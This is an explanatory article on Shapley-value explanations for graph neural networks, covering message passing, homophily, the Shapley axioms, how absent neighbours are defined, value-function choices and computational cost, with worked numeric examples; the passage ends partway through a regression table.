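# Testing the faithfulness of Shapley-based explanations for graph neural networks

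## How a graph neural network uses a node's neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Its output for a node depends on that node's own data and on the data of the nodes around it. GNNs remain the dominant approach to graph data. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud detection, product recommendation and arrival-time prediction among their industrial uses. When a GNN flags an account as fraudulent, someone may want to know which neighbouring accounts the output depended on. Explanation methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, give each neighbour a score. It is hard to test whether these scores describe the model correctly, and the first difficulty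 comes from the input a GNN uses.

### Papers, words and subjects

Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers, is the usual teaching example. Each paper is a node, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each node has a feature vector of 1,433 numbers that record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Each node also has a label, which is one of seven subjects such as neural networks or genetic algorithms. Two other citation networks, CiteSeer and PubMed, have the same form.

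Node classification means predicting missing node labels from every node's features, every edge and a few known labels. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a model on 20 labels per subject. On Cora, this meant that 140 papers were labelled, about 5% of the total, though the model received the words of all 2,708 papers.

The "true labels" in Cora are the labels recorded in the dataset, and they may be unreliable. Platonov and colleagues point out that a paper does not always have a single topic, and they cite earlier work in which many nodes of the citation datasets appear to be mislabelled.

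### Message passing

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) brought at least eight existing models under one scheme, called message passing. Every node $i$ holds a vector $h_i$, which starts as the node's features, $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$. Each layer then replaces all these vectors at once, in three steps. In notation lightly adapted from *GNNShap* (Akkas and Azad, 2024), layer $l$ works as follows.

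1. Message: for each neighbour $j$ of node $i$, the layer computes $m_{ij}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}, r_{ij})$, where $r_{ij}$ describes the edge between them.
2. Aggregation: it combines the messages from the whole neighbourhood $N(i)$ into one vector, $M_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{(l)} : j \in N(i)\})$. A sum or a mean will do, since neighbours come in no particular order.
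3. Update: it merges that vector with the node's previous one, $h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPD}(M_i^{(l)}, h_i^{(l-1)})$.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a simple and much-used instance. For a single node its layer reads

$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j^{(l-1)} W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights, the same for every node, and $d_i$ is the number of $i$'s neighbours plus one. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In the last layer, a softmax replaces it and turns the class scores into probabilities. The sum includes $i$ itself as well as its neighbours, as if each node had an edge to itself, called a self-loop.

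A chain of three papers, $v - w - u$, shows what the second layer adds. Suppose each layer takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, with no weights and no $\sigma$. After one layer,

$$h_v^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_v + x_w), \qquad h_w^{(1)} = \tfrac{1}{3}(x_v + x_w + x_u).$$

Nothing from $u$ has reached $v$ yet. The second layer averages these two vectors:

$$h_v^{(2)} = \tfrac{5}{12}x_v + \tfrac{5}{12}x_w + \tfrac{1}{6}x_u.$$

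With the second layer, $u$ also affects the result, through $w$. A paper one step beyond $u$ would need a third layer. In general, $L$ layers bring a node features from at most $L$ steps away.

Without self-loops, one layer on the same chain gives $h_v^{(1)} = x_w$, which leaves out the target's own words. Two layers give $h_v^{(2)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_v + x_u)$, which includes the target's words but leaves out those of $w$, its only direct neighbour. Some GNNs avoid this problem without a self-loop because their update step adds the node's previous vector separately.

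The target's computational graph consists of the nodes and edges that can affect its prediction. For a two-layer GNN, this is slightly smaller than the full two-step neighbourhood because it excludes edges between two papers that are both two steps from the target. A message along such an edge would need one layer to cross the edge and two more to reach the target. Akkas and Azad delete these edges before computing any scores, which on Cora removes 78 edges per target on average. In a GCN, however, a deleted edge can still change the weight on a message that reaches the target, because the factor $d_j$ counts all of $j$'s edges, including the deleted ones.

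### Where the labels go

Known labels enter a GCN during training, through the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \ln Z_{i,\,y_i}.$$

$Z_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the model assigns to node $i$'s known label $y_i$. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities are high. After training, the prediction for node $v$ is a function $f(A, X, v)$ of the edges $A$ and the features $X$, and it does not take the neighbours' true labels as input. For example, correcting a cited paper's label in the Cora files after training would not change the output for the citing paper.

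The neighbours' features matter a great deal. Kipf and Welling compared their GCN with a network that did not average over neighbours and so classified each paper by its own words alone.

| Dataset | Papers | Citation links | Word features | Subjects | Accuracy of GCN | Accuracy from own words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
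| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

### Homophily

Citation networks suit GNNs because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. The general name for this tendency of linked nodes to share a label is homophily. Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024), in *Graph as a Feature*, give the usual measure for a single node $u$ with $d_u$ neighbours (this time without the extra one for a self-loop):

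$$\mathcal{H}(u) = \frac{1}{d_u}\sum_{v \in N(u)} \mathbb{1}(y_u = y_v).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise, so $\mathcal{H}(u)$ is the fraction of $u$'s neighbours that have the same label as $u$. A paper with four neighbours, three of them on its own subject, scores 0.75. For a whole graph, one can average $\mathcal{H}(u)$ over the nodes or compute the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. Graphs with a low value are heterophilous.

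On a homophilous graph, averaging over neighbours gives the model more text on the same subject, and a GNN can rely on this very heavily. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help*, Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues (2025) took a graph of 13,752 Amazon products, in which 77.7% of edges join products of the same category, and replaced every product's features with random noise. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of a logistic regression that used only the features fell from 0.833 to 0.079, while that of the graph convolutional network went from 0.853 to 0.859.

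Subedi and colleagues describe this as a weighted vote among neighbours, but the votes cannot be labels because the model receives no labels at prediction time. Labels more likely affect predictions through the model's weights. Each product keeps its own noise vector, which identifies it, and training can teach the model to associate the vectors around labelled products with those products' categories. The model then applies the same association to a new product with the same neighbours. If this is right, a neighbour's label can influence a prediction without being an input to it, but only if that label was used in training.

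A GNN can also do well with no homophily. Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, give a small example in which every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Blue nodes have the feature 0 and orange nodes the feature 1. One round of averaging over neighbours gives every blue node the value 1 and every orange node the value 0, so the classes separate perfectly. The neighbours determine each node's prediction even though none of them shares its label. More generally, they prove that a GCN tends to give nodes of one class similar vectors if those nodes have similar mixes of neighbours. The GCN can tell two classes apart only if their mixes differ.

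Their evidence from real graphs is weaker. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs where under a quarter of edges join nodes of the same class, a GCN reached 68.0% and 54.5% accuracy, compared with 48.1% and 31.7% for a network that used only node features. However, Platonov and colleagues note that both datasets contain many duplicated nodes, which leak answers from the training set into the test set. The blue-and-orange example does not depend on these datasets.

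Neighbours can also make predictions worse. In one Amazon category, only about half of a product's neighbours were of the same class, while the product's own features already predicted its class well. When labels were scarce, the GCN scored 3.0 points below logistic regression in this category. The neighbours still influenced the GCN's output, so an accurate explanation of the model has to include them.

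### Models that do take labels as input

Some models are exceptions to the rule that labels stay out of the input. The oldest is label propagation, which ignores features and spreads the known labels along the edges. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Masked Label Prediction*, combined the two approaches in a model called UniMP. Its starting vectors are

$$H^{(0)} = X + \hat{Y}W_d,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ has a row for each node that encodes its label if known and contains only zeros if not, and $W_d$ converts that row to the length of the feature vector. Trained naively, such a model would learn to copy each node's label from its own input. Shi and colleagues therefore hide a random portion of the labels at every training step and have the model predict the hidden ones. At prediction time all known labels go in. *Why Propagate Alone?* (2021) analyses the same device under the name "label trick".

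The newest graph models have made the exception more important. They adapt networks that learn, from a large number of synthetic datasets, to take in a whole table of labelled examples and predict the rest in one pass. *LoGIC* (2026) writes the prediction for node $v$ as

$$\hat{y}_v = f\big(r(v) \mid \{(r(u), y_u) : u \in S\}\big),$$

with $r(v)$ a row of numbers that describes the node and $S$ a set of labelled nodes. The labels $y_u$ are plainly inputs here, and $S$ may take in labelled nodes from anywhere in the graph. One such model, GraphPFN, came first on all ten datasets that Platonov and colleagues tried, once they had fine-tuned it on each. Ordinary GNNs keep a large advantage in speed, typically under a second per run against anything from seconds to minutes.

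Even GNNs that take labels as input receive only the known labels. With the standard 140 training labels on Cora, about 95% of papers would have no label to include. An ordinary GNN, which the rest of this discussion assumes, receives no paper's label as input.

### Explaining one prediction

A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to identify what one output of a trained model depended on. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) call their method "local" because it explains a single prediction, and "model-agnostic" because it doesn't need access to the model's weights. For a GNN, the explanation is usually a set of nodes or edges, such as the two citations that led a model to class a paper under genetic algorithms.

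Such a statement can answer three different questions: what the model used, what it should have used given how the labels arise, and what a person finds convincing. Suppose the target paper cites a genetic-algorithms paper with a short, generic text and a neural-networks paper full of words like "population" and "evolution". The model may have relied mainly on the second. Someone going by the subject labels would point to the first, and a reader who skimmed both texts might choose either.

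Faithfulness concerns only the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's prediction depends on. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), the usual check is whether the explanation contains "all and only the elements responsible for the prediction". Few explanations would fully pass this check, and in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

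Plausibility is agreement with an outside standard, and the literature tends to treat the other two questions as part of it. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) introduces plausibility as consistency with human intuition, then measures it against the pattern that an accurate GNN should have learned. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) also scores plausibility against a pattern in the data, separately from faithfulness. Its model is faithful by construction because the contributions it reports add up exactly to the output.

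That outside standard is most reliable in synthetic data. In one benchmark that Longa and colleagues use, 50 of 1,000 nodes are "infected", and a node's label depends on its distance from the nearest infected node. For a node one or two steps away, the right explanation is a path from an infected node. But if two infected nodes are within reach, either path justifies the label, and the network may have relied on one or both. Real graphs rarely come with a known correct explanation, which is why the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes faithfulness as much harder to establish than plausibility.

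## The Shapley value as a score for a neighbour

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payoff among players. To explain a GNN's prediction with this rule, we treat the target node's neighbours as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and score each neighbour by its share.

### Players, coalitions and orders

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$. A coalition $S$ is any subset of the players, and $v(S)$ is what it earns on its own. Here the players are the target's neighbours, and $v(S)$ is the trained model's output for the target when only the neighbours in $S$ are present. The model's weights stay fixed.

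When neighbour $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the output changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This is $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually depends on which neighbours are already there. A cited paper on genetic algorithms might shift the prediction a lot if it is the target's only neighbour, and hardly at all if it joins five similar papers. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all $n!$ orders in which the players could join:

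$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same players before $i$. Grouping them gives the more common form,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those members, and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the players after $i$.

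### An example with three neighbours

Suppose a target node has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which send it the signals 2, 1 and −1. The model adds the signals that arrive, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Its score for class 1 is therefore

$$v(S) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j\in S} s_j - 1\Big),$$

and it predicts class 1 if this score is above 0.5. The maximum plays the part of ReLU in a real GNN layer. The −1 stands for everything that does not come from the neighbours, such as the target's own features.

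| Neighbours present | Sum of signals | $v(S)$ | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a, b$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $a, c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b, c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a, b, c$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With all three neighbours present, the score is 1 and the model predicts class 1. The six possible orders give these marginal contributions:

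| Order of joining | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a, c, b$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $b, a, c$ | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| $b, c, a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c, a, b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $c, b, a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0.5** | **−0.5** |

For example, in the order $b, a, c$, $b$ brings the sum of signals to 1, which leaves the score at 0. Then $a$ raises the score to 2 and $c$ lowers it to 1. The three averages add up to 1, which is the difference between the score with all neighbours and the score with none.

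### The four axioms

Shapley proved that this average is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms below, stated for the neighbours of a target node.

1. Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the output with the whole neighbourhood minus the output with no neighbours. When Akkas and Azad write that the scores sum to the prediction itself, their sum includes $v(\emptyset)$ as an extra term.
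2. Symmetry: two neighbours get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. Two cited papers with identical words and equivalent links would qualify.
3. Dummy: a neighbour gets 0 if adding it never changes the output, whichever others are present.
4. Additivity: if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, a neighbour's score for that model is the sum of its scores for the other two.

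Additivity is the least obvious of these axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules would also satisfy the other three axioms, such as giving an equal share to every neighbour that is not a dummy (1/3 each in the example).

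With additivity, only one answer remains. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the proof. Any game with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount if every member of some group is present and nothing otherwise. Within a simple game, the dummy axiom gives 0 to everyone outside the group. Symmetry and efficiency split the amount equally among its members. Additivity then adds up the shares. The three-neighbour game breaks down as

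$$v(S) = [a\in S] + [a,b\in S] - [a,c\in S],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. So $a$ gets $1 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 1$, $b$ gets $\tfrac12$ and $c$ gets $-\tfrac12$, the same values as before.

The breakdown also shows that neither $b$ nor $c$ has any effect unless $a$ is present, which nobody could tell from the scores 1, 0.5 and −0.5. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the amounts in such a breakdown Möbius interactions. Its method reports joint effects of groups of nodes alongside the individual scores.

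### What sign and size mean

A neighbour's score is positive if it raises the output on average and negative if it lowers it. In the example, $a$ and $b$ support class 1 and $c$ counts against it. Some work uses the opposite convention. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) scores the absence of an edge by subtracting the output with the edge from the output without it. With this convention, an edge with a strongly negative score supports the prediction, and $a$ would score −1.

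The size of a Shapley value is in the units of the model's output, so if the output is a probability, each value lies between −1 and 1. A Shapley value averages the effects of many changes, so it need not equal the effect of any one of them. For example, removing $b$ from the full neighbourhood lowers the output from 1 to 0, a drop twice as large as $b$'s Shapley value of 1/2.

A positive score also doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the output further. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model of one input, $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so an input of $x=1$, with output 2, gets a score of +2, even though moving $x$ in either direction from 1 lowers the output.

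### What counts as absent

So far, an absent neighbour has sent nothing. Suppose instead that it stays in place and sends the average signal, $(2+1-1)/3 = 2/3$. The model and its output for the real neighbourhood stay the same, but most of the other coalition values change.

| Neighbours present | $v(S)$, absent neighbours deleted | $v(S)$, absent neighbours average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
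| $a$ | 1 | 7/3 |
| $b$ | 0 | 4/3 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a, b$ | 2 | 8/3 |
| $a, c$ | 0 | 2/3 |
| $b, c$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a, b, c$ | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values become $10/9$ for $a$, $5/18$ for $b$ and $-25/18$ for $c$. The score with the largest absolute value is now $c$'s instead of $a$'s.

This is because each neighbour is now compared with an average one. The signal of $c$ is $5/3$ below the average, that of $a$ is $4/3$ above it, and that of $b$ is $1/3$ above it. If the model were linear, the scores would equal these differences, but the maximum in the formula shrinks each of them to five-sixths of its size.

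Three average neighbours produce the same output as the real three, so the new scores cancel out and add up to 0. The scores from deletion add up to 1, because the target's output is 1 with its real neighbours and would be 0 with none.

Neither set of scores contains an error. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend scores of the second kind by arguing that a value far from its mean contributes more to an unusual output. On this view, a neighbour that sends exactly the average signal should score 0, even if the model gives that signal a large weight.

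### Absence in a graph

Graph methods have used both approaches. Duval and Malliaros isolate an absent node by cutting its edges, which removes its influence completely. Muschalik and colleagues keep every node and edge and replace an absent node's features with their average over the whole graph. Akkas and Azad drop individual edges.

Deleting absent nodes can also cut off nodes that are present. Take again the chain $v - w - u$, and suppose the output for $v$ is 1 if a signal from $u$ arrives and 0 otherwise, whatever $w$'s features are. If absent nodes are deleted, $u$ needs $w$ to reach the target, so each scores 0.5. If absent nodes only lose their features, the signal still passes through $w$, so $u$ scores 1 and $w$ scores 0. To preserve such indirect effects, Duval and Malliaros restore one shortest path to the target when a distant node is in the coalition but its route is not.

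Setting features to zero is a third option. It is equivalent to deletion in the three-neighbour example because the model adds its signals, but the two differ in a model that averages them. Suppose there are two neighbours with signals 2 and 0, and the output is the mean of the signals, or 0 if there are no neighbours. With deletion, the neighbour that sends 0 gets a score of −0.5, since its presence halves the mean, and the other gets 1.5. With zeroing, the scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores accurately describe the model, whose output depends on the number of neighbours as well as their signals. A GCN behaves similarly because its weights depend on the number of edges at each node.

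Each option also gives the model inputs unlike its training data. On Cora, a paper with average features would contain a small fraction of every word in the vocabulary. Muschalik and colleagues still prefer averages to deletion, because GNNs learn to handle particular graph structures, such as molecules, and perform poorly on isolated pieces of them. They leave a comparison of the options to future work.

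*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) compares two ways of treating absent nodes, but on only 15 small molecule graphs. It fits a simplified model to a GNN's coalition values and computes Shapley values from that model. Its scores for individual nodes had a cosine similarity with the exact values of 0.9999 when absent nodes took average features and 0.989 when they were deleted. For joint effects of pairs of nodes, the figures were 0.991 and 0.886, even though the simplified model for deletion was larger. The paper's explanation is that deletion changes the routes along which messages pass, so the output changes less smoothly from one coalition to the next. These results show how easy each game is to approximate, but not which game gives the better account of the GNN.

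### The players and the output

Methods also differ in what they treat as a player and which output they divide.

| Method | Players | Absent players | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duval and Malliaros | All nodes except the target, and the target's own features | Nodes isolated, features set to the dataset average | Score of the predicted class |
| Akkas and Azad | Directed edges in the computational graph | Edges dropped | Model's prediction, for example a probability |
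| Muschalik and colleagues | All nodes | Features set to the graph average | Raw score of the predicted class |

Akkas and Azad choose edges because they find them more natural and more fine-grained. When each neighbour has a single edge to the target, as in the three-neighbour example, dropping the edge is the same as deleting the neighbour. With more layers, the two are no longer equivalent. In the chain $v - w - u$, the edge from $w$ to $v$ carries $u$'s signal as well as $w$'s own. The two edges on the route therefore score 0.5 each, although $w$'s own features play no part. Scoring $w$ as a node then requires a further rule for combining edge scores.

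The choice of players also determines which effects the scores leave out. If the target's own features are not players, their effect stays in $v(\emptyset)$ and no score reflects it. If a paper's own words are enough to predict its subject, its neighbours could then have scores near 0.

The number of players also affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change every feature's score even when the model's output stays the same for every realistic input. A similar problem occurs in graphs. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one neighbour mentions "evolution" and 0 otherwise. If two neighbours mention it, each gets a score of 0.5. If a third does too, the output is still 1, but each score falls to 1/3. A low score may therefore mean only that a neighbour has many substitutes.

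*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that a single logistic model has three outputs: a raw score (the log-odds), a probability and a yes-or-no decision. The three-neighbour example shows the effect of switching between them. To get a probability, suppose the model passes $v(S) - 0.5$ through the logistic function, so that a probability above one half means class 1. The decision is 1 if the model predicts class 1 and 0 if not. Absent neighbours are deleted in all three rows.

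| Output | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.237 | 0.114 | −0.106 | 0.245 |
| Decision | 0.833 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 1 |

The order from $a$ to $c$ stays the same, but $b$ and $c$ are equal in size only for the raw score. For the decision, $b$ counts twice as much as $c$. Muschalik and colleagues use raw scores because contributions naturally add up on that scale, whereas probabilities compress differences near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is the same size in probability as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, but about 18 times as large in log-odds.

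### Do the axioms make the explanation correct?

The axioms are the usual argument for preferring Shapley values to other scores. They guarantee a fair division of $v$, but the explainer builds $v$ from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers had cited Shapley's uniqueness result to support methods that gave very different scores. The scores differed because the methods produced the unique fair divisions of different games, each with its own $v$.

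A related limit is that the scores depend only on the model's outputs for the coalitions, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes explicit. With three neighbours, there are eight such outputs. Two GNNs that give the same output for each coalition get identical scores, however much they differ on other neighbourhoods.

The gap between $v$ and the model is widest when $v$ also depends on the data. One common definition, the conditional value function, is

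$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the average output over cases that match the input on the features in $S$. Janzing and colleagues apply it to the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. They suppose that both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree. For the input $(1,1)$, the coalition values are $1/2$ for no features and 1 for every other coalition, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. So $x_2$ scores $1/4$, although the function never uses it. The dummy axiom still holds for $v$, in which $x_2$ does make a difference. It fails for $f$, which is what the user wanted to understand.

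This happens with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the conditional method gave the other seven non-zero scores. The method's results were also unstable. If no other case shares any of the input's exact values, every non-empty coalition matches only the input itself, and all the features get the same score. A little random noise in the data is enough to cause this.

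The alternative is an interventional value function, which fills in absent features without regard to those present. This gives $x_2$ a score of 0 in Janzing and colleagues' example. They argue that this approach is right in principle because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the real-world quantities those inputs measure.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied to Kumar and colleagues that both kinds of value function are useful, for different purposes. They tested this in two settings:

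- For a model of loan defaults, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.
- For a model of drug response, they simulated responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40, since it spread credit over correlated genes that the model had left out.

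The loan result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, the interventional score equals the effect of setting a feature to its average, so a test that sets features to their averages will favour that score. The gene result is more informative because the list of 40 genes used to judge the scores does not come from the model. For the same reason, it shows which scores reveal more about the biology, and an explanation can do well on it while crediting genes that the model does not use.

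For neighbours in a graph, the difference could be large. On a homophilous graph, the words of one cited paper help predict the words of the others. A conditional value function would use the neighbours that are present to predict those that are absent. A neighbour that the model ignores could then get a high score because it resembles neighbours that the model relies on. Such a score would reflect the citation network as well as the GNN. Deleting nodes, dropping edges and inserting fixed averages all avoid this, so they are better suited to questions of faithfulness.

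They are still open to the other half of the objection from Kumar and colleagues, who call the problem a catch-22. Conditional methods can credit features that the model ignores, while interventional methods test the model on unrealistic inputs. A model's behaviour on such inputs may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building a model that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases used by SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley explanations. SHAP's scores then made the model look fair.

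Some researchers add causal knowledge about the data to escape the dilemma. For example, *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the arrows of a causal diagram as the players. Those arrows represent causal effects between features, whereas a GNN's edges carry messages, so citation links could not simply replace the arrows.

### When a correct average misleads

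Other critics accept the game but question whether an average of marginal contributions measures importance at all. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If the features have the values 1, 1 and 100, each scores $100/3$. They see this as a failure to distinguish the features. One could answer that the equal split is reasonable, since replacing any one of them with its average would reduce the output to 0.

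A harder case comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their model has two features, each 0 or 1. If $x_1=1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1=0$, the output is $3/2$ when $x_2=1$ and $-1/2$ when $x_2=0$. For the input $(1,1)$, then, $x_1$ settles the output by itself. With all four inputs equally likely, the coalition values are:

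$$v(\emptyset)=\tfrac34,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=\tfrac54,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

So $\phi_1 = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot(-\tfrac14) = 0$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac14$. The feature that determines the output gets a score of zero, and the other feature gets all the credit. An interventional value function would give the same scores, because the features are independent and so the two definitions coincide.

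Adding $x_1$ raises the expected output when $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by the same amount when $x_2$ is known. The two effects cancel, so $x_1$ correctly scores 0. The dummy axiom guarantees that a neighbour with no effect scores 0, but a neighbour that does affect the output can also score 0.

Critics disagree about how much of the approach this discredits. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", whereas *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem solely to the choice of value function. Létoffé and colleagues take the second position and propose a replacement value function, in which $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0 in their example.

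They compared the resulting rankings with those of SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated is too strong for a small dataset of iris flowers, where the overlap was 0.84. The comparison shows that the two games differ in practice, but it cannot show which ranking is right.

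The replacement also loses information. Suppose that each of the three neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ can only be present or absent. Having $a$ and $b$ present guarantees class 1 whether or not $c$ is there, and no smaller set does so. The Shapley values are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The value of 0 for $c$ is correct in that $c$ cannot overturn the prediction while $a$ and $b$ are both present, but it no longer shows that $c$ lowered the score from 2 to 1.

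### The case for choosing a game openly

Sundararajan and Najmi keep the Shapley value and prove a new uniqueness result for the version in which absent features take their values from one fixed reference input. The axioms apply to the model's function, so a feature that the function ignores always scores 0. Someone has to choose the reference, which they regard as an advantage because the choice can reflect what the user wants to know. To explain a refused loan, for example, one can choose a reference with the applicant's own age. Age then scores 0, and all the credit goes to things the applicant could change.

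Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that no method of this kind is free of assumptions and that two methods can disagree without either being wrong, so a study should report its assumptions along with its scores. This addresses the objection that Shapley values are arbitrary, but only for users who know which comparison they want. Unrealistic inputs remain a problem, and opposing effects can still cancel.

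For a GNN, the purpose of the explanation often determines the comparison. An investigator who asks whether an account would still look fraudulent without its link to a certain neighbour needs a game in which absence means deleting that link. For an investigator who asks why the account looks more fraudulent than others with as many links, average neighbours are a more natural reference. The two games can rank the same neighbours differently, as they do with $a$ and $c$, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

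## Computing Shapley values on graphs

The choice of players, output and meaning of absence determines every Shapley value, but calculating them can take far too long. With $n$ players there are $2^n$ coalitions, and each needs one model call, a run of the GNN on an altered input. The three-neighbour example needs eight calls, and twenty players need about a million.

On Cora, an average test node has 46 edges that can affect the prediction of a two-layer GNN. Akkas and Azad, who treat edges as players, evaluated about 150,000 coalitions a second on one graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, evaluating all $2^{46}$ coalitions for a single node would take about 15 years.

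The simplest shortcut is to average contributions over a random sample of joining orders. In the three-neighbour example, $b$ contributes 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so averaging over $m$ random orders gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. A hundred orders give a standard error of 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many orders. Most graph methods are instead designed to get more information from each model call, or to prove that most calls can be skipped.

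### A regression that returns Shapley values

GraphSVX and GNNShap both build on Kernel SHAP, a 2017 method for tabular data. It looks for scores that, when added up over the members of a coalition, come as close as possible to the coalition's value:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The kernel weight $\pi(S)$ sets how much each coalition counts. It is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. With these weights and all $2^n$ coalitions, the resulting scores are the Shapley values.

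With three neighbours, the other six coalitions all have weight 1/3, and the best fit is $\phi_a=1$, $\phi_b=0.5$ and $\phi_c=-0.5$, as before.

| Neighbours present | $v(S)$ | Sum of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $c$ | 0 | −0.5 |
| $a, b$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| $a, c$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b, c$ | 0 | 0 |

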